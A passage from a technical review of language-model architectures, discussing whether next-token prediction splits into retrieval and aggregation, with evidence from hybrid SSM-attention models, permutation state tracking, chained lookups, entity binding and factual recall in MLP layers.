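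These scores come from single runs on only 15 to 31 billion training tokens. On MMLU, both designs scored between 25% and 27% at every size, close to guessing, so those results don't show which design is better at matching answers to letters. After training on similar tasks, the largest GSM correctly answered 123 of 128 retrieval questions on texts of about a million tokens, but Zheng and colleagues give no baseline scores for these questions.

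Their comparison of retrieval schedules is more informative. In models with 500 million parameters, increasing the number of retrieval stages from one to three raised accuracy on RULER retrieval tasks from 83.3% to 94.3%, and using ten stages gave no further gain. Ordinary prediction error hardly changed.

GSM shows that later layers can work without searching the distant text. It does not separate retrieval from aggregation, because the encoder does both and the decoder still selects among its 640 entries. Only the decoder's memory has a fixed size, since the encoder keeps the whole history in its cache.

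### When a hybrid needs less than either pure type

*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) proves that some tasks favour hybrids. In one task, selective copying, the model reads a long text of ordinary tokens and number tokens. It must find the last number, $n$, and output the $n$-th token from the end. If the last number is 3, the answer is the third token from the end, but the 3 may be thousands of tokens back.

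Let $N$ be the largest possible number, $M$ the number of ordinary tokens in the vocabulary and $L$ the length of the text. An SSM's state must hold on the order of $N \log M$ bits, because any of the recent tokens could be needed later. In a Transformer whose layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, the combined length of the windows must be proportional to $L$, or the model may not be able to access the last number.

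A two-layer hybrid avoids both problems. An SSM layer carries the last number forward, and an attention layer uses it to find the right token. The attention window is proportional to $N$ and does not grow with the length of the text. The number of parameters grows only with powers of the logarithms of the vocabulary size and the text length.

The hybrid uses less memory than the windowed Transformer. Its saving over the pure SSM is less clear, because its window still has to hold about $N$ tokens, roughly as much information as the bound requires of the SSM's state. Cooper and colleagues describe the hybrid's advantage over the SSM as a smaller model size, which assumes that a larger state needs more parameters.

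Trained models behaved as the construction suggests. Hybrids with about 2,000 parameters learned selective copying perfectly, while pure models with six times as many reached about 90%. When the attention layer came first, the hybrid did no better than the pure models. The SSM therefore determines where the attention layer attends, much as an Address block does. The proofs cover only synthetic tasks.

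### Which controls would isolate the split?

A successful design shows that a model can separate retrieval from aggregation, but an ordinary Transformer may still mix them. During distillation on 12 billion tokens, SSM heads can learn to do the attention heads' work in a different way. A test of the original Transformer would limit or replace heads without training, as RazorAttention does, and compare the result with doing the same to randomly chosen heads.

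Details of the architecture can matter more than the choice of heads. In *HydraHead*, keeping the same attention heads but changing positional encoding, gating and similar components raised the score on shorter needle tests from 35.3% to 85.6%. The training recipe also matters. With more data and longer training texts, HydraHead's lead over HypeNet, a hybrid that assigns attention by layer, grew from 2.5 to 13.2 points on the longer needle tests, partly because HypeNet's score fell. Each design in a comparison should therefore have its own tuned training recipe.

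Cache size is another possible explanation. HydraHead's cache was 35% as large as the original model's, while the layer-based hybrids' caches were 25% as large. Several heads can share one set of keys and values, so two models with equal numbers of attention heads may need different amounts of memory. A fair test would match the total memory in bytes.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, changed how much retrieval each type of layer did without changing the architecture or the cache. They trained small hybrids to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 blanks. The recurrent layers learned to retrieve before the attention layers did, and ended up doing most of the retrieval. When the researchers froze the recurrent layers partway through training, the attention layers' contribution rose sharply. In language models with up to a billion parameters,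 freezing the recurrent layers early in training improved both general prediction and retrieval. Cache size can't explain these gains, but the unusual training schedule might. Freezing the attention layers for the same period would show whether it matters which layers are frozen.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Bick and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and larger models may spread retrieval over more heads. RTPurbo works at 30 billion parameters, but it keeps ordinary attention to nearby text in every head.

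Ranking heads on the dictionary task also fails to separate the two operations, because the task needs both Gather Heads and Aggregate Heads. A better test would compare two hybrids with equal memory, one that keeps only the Aggregate Heads as attention and one that keeps only the Gather Heads. If fixed-size states are enough for aggregation, the first hybrid should keep most of the original model's recall and the second should lose it.

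## What does prediction need besides retrieval and aggregation?

A hybrid that keeps exactly the right attention heads could still fail if prediction requires some other operation. This text may call for one:

> The key is in box A, the coin is in box B and the ring is in box C. Swap the contents of A and B. Then swap the contents of B and C. The key is now in box

The answer is C, but it would be B if the two swaps happened in the opposite order. Both versions contain the same starting positions and the same swaps, so a sum that ignores order gives the same result for both. Researchers call this kind of problem *state tracking*.

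Information about position lets a summary record which swap came first, but the model still has to work out what the swaps do together. Suppose the vector $h_0$ lists the contents of the boxes, and the matrices $P_1$ and $P_2$ carry out the two swaps. Then

$$h_2 = P_2 P_1 h_0, \qquad P_2 P_1 \neq P_1 P_2$$

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects, and the task is to compose permutations in the right order. Some state tracking is easier. To determine whether a light is on, a model needs only the starting state and a count of the times someone has flipped the switch.

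### Why a fixed number of layers falls short

A Transformer carries out a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the text is. Earlier theoretical work showed that this confines it to TC⁰, a class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that the same limit applies to two common kinds of SSM: those that use the same transition matrix $A$ at every step, such as S4, and those with diagonal transition matrices, such as Mamba.

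Composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, whose circuits may grow in depth with the logarithm of the input's length. If the two classes differ, as researchers widely believe, then no Transformer, S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can compose arbitrarily long sequences of these permutations.

Within a layer, diagonal SSMs struggle with state tracking because a diagonal matrix only multiplies each entry of the state by its own number. Multiplying by 0.5 and then by 0.9 gives the same result as the reverse, and no such step can swap two entries. Memory isn't the limit, since the 120 possible arrangements of five objects fit in seven bits. Recall, by contrast, needs memory that grows with the number of details.

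Merrill and colleagues also trained models on three tasks, each with 60 possible states. Single-layer nonlinear recurrent networks learned all three at every length tested. In the two tasks where order mattered, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers to stay above 90% accuracy as sequences got longer. Constant-depth circuits can in theory solve one of those two tasks, so the proof doesn't explain why the models needed more layers for it.

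It is less clear how often predicting ordinary text requires such tracking, because the wording can make it unnecessary. If the text said "the key goes into box C", a model could retrieve the latest statement about the key. Merrill and colleagues note that the format of Kim and Schuster's (2023) entity-tracking test is not in the hard class. Tracking a chess game is in that class if each move gives only a piece's start and end squares, but it may be easier in standard notation, which also names the piece.

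### How Transformers compose the swaps

The limit concerns sequences of unbounded length, so a Transformer with enough layers can still follow a moderate number of swaps. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. The models seemed to combine neighbouring permutations in a tree, using the fact that the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same:

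$$a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)$$

In the idealised version, the vector at each position holds the combined effect of the last two permutations after one layer, the last four after two layers and the last eight after three. Seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. Most of these vectors describe what a stretch of the sequence would do to any arrangement of the objects, rather than the current arrangement.

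To test this, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence and restored the original vectors from the start up to a chosen position, one layer at a time. The stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with depth, as expected if the model used a tree. They found no evidence that any model simulated the permutations one by one.

Some models first used a shortcut based on parity. Every permutation is odd or even, depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce. In these models, certain early heads attended to the odd permutations, and the model computed whether the combined permutation was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible answers. This step is aggregation, since the order of the permutations doesn't affect the result. The models then used a tree for the rest of the computation. Two training runs could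 produce different methods merely because the data came in a different order. Models that used the shortcut were generally less accurate on longer sequences, though in both groups accuracy dropped steeply beyond a length close to that of the training sequences.

One can describe each branch of the tree as fetching an earlier summary and combining it with a local one. The fetching counts as retrieval, although the head may choose the position by distance alone. But combining two permutations means multiplying them, which a weighted average of their vectors doesn't do. The MLP layers presumably do much of the multiplication. Li and colleagues trained their models specifically on permutations, so the experiments don't show whether models use the same method on natural language.

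### Recurrences that can rearrange their state

An SSM can follow swaps within a single layer if its transition matrix depends on the current token and can move information between entries of the state. Mamba-3, which Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, introduced, takes a step in this direction by letting each token rotate pairs of entries. For the light switch, if $x_t$ is 1 when someone flips the switch and 0 otherwise, the update is

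$$h_t = R(\pi x_t)\,h_{t-1}$$

where $R(\theta)$ rotates the state by the angle $\theta$. Each flip gives half a turn, so two flips bring the state back to where it started. Mamba-2 can only shrink its state or keep it as it is. On a scale where guessing scores about zero, Mamba-3 scored 100% on this task and Mamba-2 scored 0.9%. On modular arithmetic with brackets, the scores were 87.8% and 0.9%.

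However, the light-switch task doesn't test order. Rotations of the same pair of entries give the same result in any order, so they can't represent the box swaps directly. Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) tested permutations in *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*. Mamba-2 scored 66% with three objects, 43% with four and 26% with five, while an LSTM scored 100% on all three tasks. A linear recurrence that divides its state into small blocks and mixes entries freely within each block also solved all three tasks. With blocks of five entries, it needed only about 200,000 parameters for the five-object task.

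Another of their designs could flip and rotate its state but restricted how the entries mixed, and it failed when there were more objects. Rotation alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and Mamba-3's good scores don't show that it could follow the boxes.

Better state tracking also doesn't bring better recall. With 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-3 scored 28.5% on SWDE, a test of finding facts in web pages, compared with 30.7% for Mamba-2 and 48.9% for a Transformer. The two abilities aren't perfectly separate, since a variant of Mamba-3 that does more computation per step reached 36.3%, and Mamba-3 beat Mamba-2 on several artificial needle tests. But the results agree with the theory in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) that some linear recurrences can track states that Transformers can't, while their bounded memory still limits recall.

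### Is an ordered update a kind of aggregation?

Tracking the contents of the boxes counts as aggregation under the definition used here, because the final contents are a fixed-size summary that depends on many positions. An SSM with unrestricted transition matrices also fits the mixing-matrix formula, in which every output is a weighted sum over positions.

The construction that Merrill and colleagues use to prove that such an SSM can track state shows how little this means. Only a special token at the start writes anything into the state. Every later token contributes zero to the sum, so a single term remains:

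$$h_t = A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_2\, B x_1$$

The product of matrices in front of $x_1$ contains all the information in the text about the swaps, and the sum, which is supposed to do the aggregating, contributes nothing.

Aggregation is a more useful category if it covers only simple functions, such as a weighted average followed by one linear map, which excludes composing permutations. Allowing any function with a fixed-size output would include state tracking, but it would also bring back the objection that the decomposition is trivial. Mamba-2 can average a text of any length but can't reliably track swaps of three objects, so a designer who treated these as one operation would misjudge what the model can do. Ordered composition is therefore a good candidate for a third operation. The suppression heads in the name-mover circuit are a weaker candidate, because they still use a query to select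 what they subtract.

### When each answer is the next question

Following the key through the boxes also resembles a chain of lookups, since each swap matters only if it involves the box where the key is now. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied chains in which every step is an ordinary retrieval:

> a = 3. b = a. c = b. c =

To answer, a model looks up "c" and finds "b", looks up "b" and finds "a", and then looks up "a" and finds 3. Induction heads solve the single-link version of this task. Muşat mixed several chains together so that models couldn't pick the only number in the prompt, and found that large language models answered almost perfectly with up to five equations.

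The number of layers limits the length of the chain. Muşat assumes that a position can attend to another only if the two already share some information, and that it then receives everything stored there. Under these assumptions, the stretch of the chain known at one position can at most triple with each layer. A model with $t$ layers can therefore follow $D$ links only if

$$t \geq \log_3(2D)$$

Five links need at least three layers, and 40 links need at least four. Real models probably need more, because the bound assumes unlimited capacity and attention in both directions.

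Muşat then trained a model with 24 layers, one head per layer and no MLPs on chains of four links. It learned slowly for about 450 passes through the training data, until an induction circuit formed abruptly in layers 14 and 21 and retrieved the first item. Soon afterwards, a head in layer 22 began reusing that circuit to retrieve the second item. A head in layer 23 then began retrieving the third, and much later a head in layer 24 began retrieving the fourth.

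The model learned this only because the training task also required the intermediate items. When Muşat required only the last item, all 64 models failed even on chains of three links, regardless of model depth. Natural text may provide similar help because it contains many shorter chains. But success with this training setup doesn't show that language models learn their chains the same way.

Chained retrieval doesn't require a new operation. Depth composes simple retrievals, and the model without MLPs is good evidence for that. But the formal version of the split has one query and one set of retrieved positions, while a chain needs a new query in each round:

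$$s^{(r)} = A\big(x_{R(q^{(r)},\,x_{1:t})}\big), \qquad q^{(r+1)} = f\big(q^{(r)}, s^{(r)}\big)$$

Here $s^{(r)}$ is what round $r$ retrieved, and $f$ turns it into the next query. One retrieval followed by one aggregation therefore describes at best a single round, not every prediction, and GSM's results showed that one round may not be enough.

### Which value belongs to which entity?

Retrieval needs the right position to contain something the query can match. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. If someone asks what Carla thinks is in the cup, both drinks are relevant, so the model needs a record of which drink goes with which person. Researchers call this association *binding*.

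*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct links characters, objects and drinks in short stories with two characters and two objects. The model gives each character, object and drink a label for its order of appearance, such as "second character". If Carla fills a cup with coffee, the position of "coffee" then collects the labels for Carla and the cup along with its own label, "second drink".

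When the model reads the question, copies of the labels for Carla and the cup reach the final token and form a query. The query matches the labels stored at "coffee", and the model retrieves the label "second drink". It then uses this label as a new query to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a *lookback*. One copy of a label is stored with the information as an address, another is stored where the model needs the information as a pointer, and attention connects the two. Unlike an induction head, which matches a token with a record of the same token, a lookback matches labels that never appear in the text.

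Researchers tested the account by copying the final token's vector from a second story into the original one. The second story reversed the order of the characters and objects and used different drinks. The correct answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea", the first drink mentioned, for the second. When they copied the vector at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The vector carried "first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the original story. When they copied the vector after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the second lookback had already fetched the word.

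The experiments used 80 stories that the model answered correctly. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that labels for order are much less reliable in longer lists. Their prompts had up to 20 short clauses, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". Among nine models from three families, they found three ways of pointing to an answer:

- The *positional* mechanism points to a place in the list, such as the second clause.
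- The *lexical* mechanism points to whatever goes with a given word, such as the thing Ann loves.
- The *reflexive* mechanism points directly to the answer word itself.

Patching between lists that paired the same words differently separated the three mechanisms. In one example, each mechanism would make the model give a different answer ("jam", "ale" or "pie"), and without patching the model answered "tea". In Gemma-2-2B, the positional mechanism dominated at both ends of a 20-item list but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle.

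Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the vector in the reflexive mechanism is a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. They patched in a pointer to "cod", a word that didn't occur in the receiving prompt. The model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later, so the earlier vector held a pointer that the model still had to match to a word in the prompt. Models need such a pointer for questions like "Who loves pie?", because "Ann" comes before "pie" in the clause, so the vector at "Ann" can't contain any information about "pie".

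A simple formula predicts how the mechanisms combine. If they point to clauses $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score for the answer in clause $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each affect one clause, with a weight that depends on which clause it is. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pointer to a single position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every clause the same probability.

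When the positional signal is weak, the model tends to choose a clause near the right one. This error differs from attention dilution, which spreads weight over all the competitors, because attention could be perfectly sharp and still land on the wrong entity. With 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became more blurred. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

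Most of binding fits the split. Collecting a clause's labels at its last entity is aggregation, much like what a Gather Head does, and looking them up later is retrieval. Binding is therefore a weaker candidate for a new operation than state tracking. But it takes more than a sharp retriever. The model also has to create distinct labels and keep them attached to the right words, which the formal version of the split assumes has already happened. Much of the computation comes before the lookup, as with the layers that build queries in Qwen3.5.

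### Knowledge and arithmetic in the weights

The next word after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" is "Paris", but the sentence doesn't contain this fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced where such facts enter the computation. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model could no longer complete the sentence correctly, then restored individual activations. Restoring the outputs of MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the name, did much to restore the correct answer. They could also replace a fact by changing the weights of a single MLP layer.

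*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes the role of attention in recalling facts. Early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at the end of its name. Information about the relation, here being in a city, moves to the final token, and attention heads then extract the matching fact. The fact a head fetches from "Tower" came from the weights, although this last step looks just like retrieval from the text because the output depends on one position chosen by a query.

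Arithmetic has a similar division of labour. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) found that, for a sum such as 17 + 26, attention carries the numbers and the operation to the final token, where later MLP layers produce the result. Retrieving 17 and 26 is not enough, because no weighting of the two gives the token "43".

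The best reply is that the split between retrieval and aggregation applies only to sequence mixers. MLP layers don't move information between positions, so what they store or calculate can't be evidence against it. The distillation results support this reply, because scores on knowledge tests hardly fell even when SSM heads replaced all the attention heads.

Retrieval from the text needs a memory that grows with the text, whereas the weights stay the same size however long the text is. Evidence about one is therefore little help in working out what the other needs. Using "retrieval" for both, for example by saying that an MLP layer looks up "Paris" with the vector for the Eiffel Tower as its query, would hide this difference.

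Restricting the split to sequence mixers makes it a much narrower claim about next-token prediction. In the classic Transformer layer, the four attention matrices have about $4d^2$ weights for vectors of $d$ numbers, and the MLP has about $8d^2$, so the claim leaves out two thirds of the layer's weights. A count of weights doesn't measure importance, but the Eiffel Tower and sum examples also suggest that much of the prediction happens outside the mixers. In both, the MLPs produce the answer after attention has moved the necessary information into place.

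Facts stored in the weights also influence what a model retrieves, so the boundary isn't clean either. In one of Muşat's examples, an encyclopedia article about llamas says that they live in herds and that a baby llama is a cria, and later describes all the females of the "herd" gathering at the birth of a cria. To predict "herd" instead of "flock", a model could use the text to get from "cria" to "llama" and from "llama" to "herd". If its weights already store the meaning of "cria", it can skip the first step and search for llamas directly. A complete description of its attention heads would therefore still have to include what the MLP layers put into their queries.
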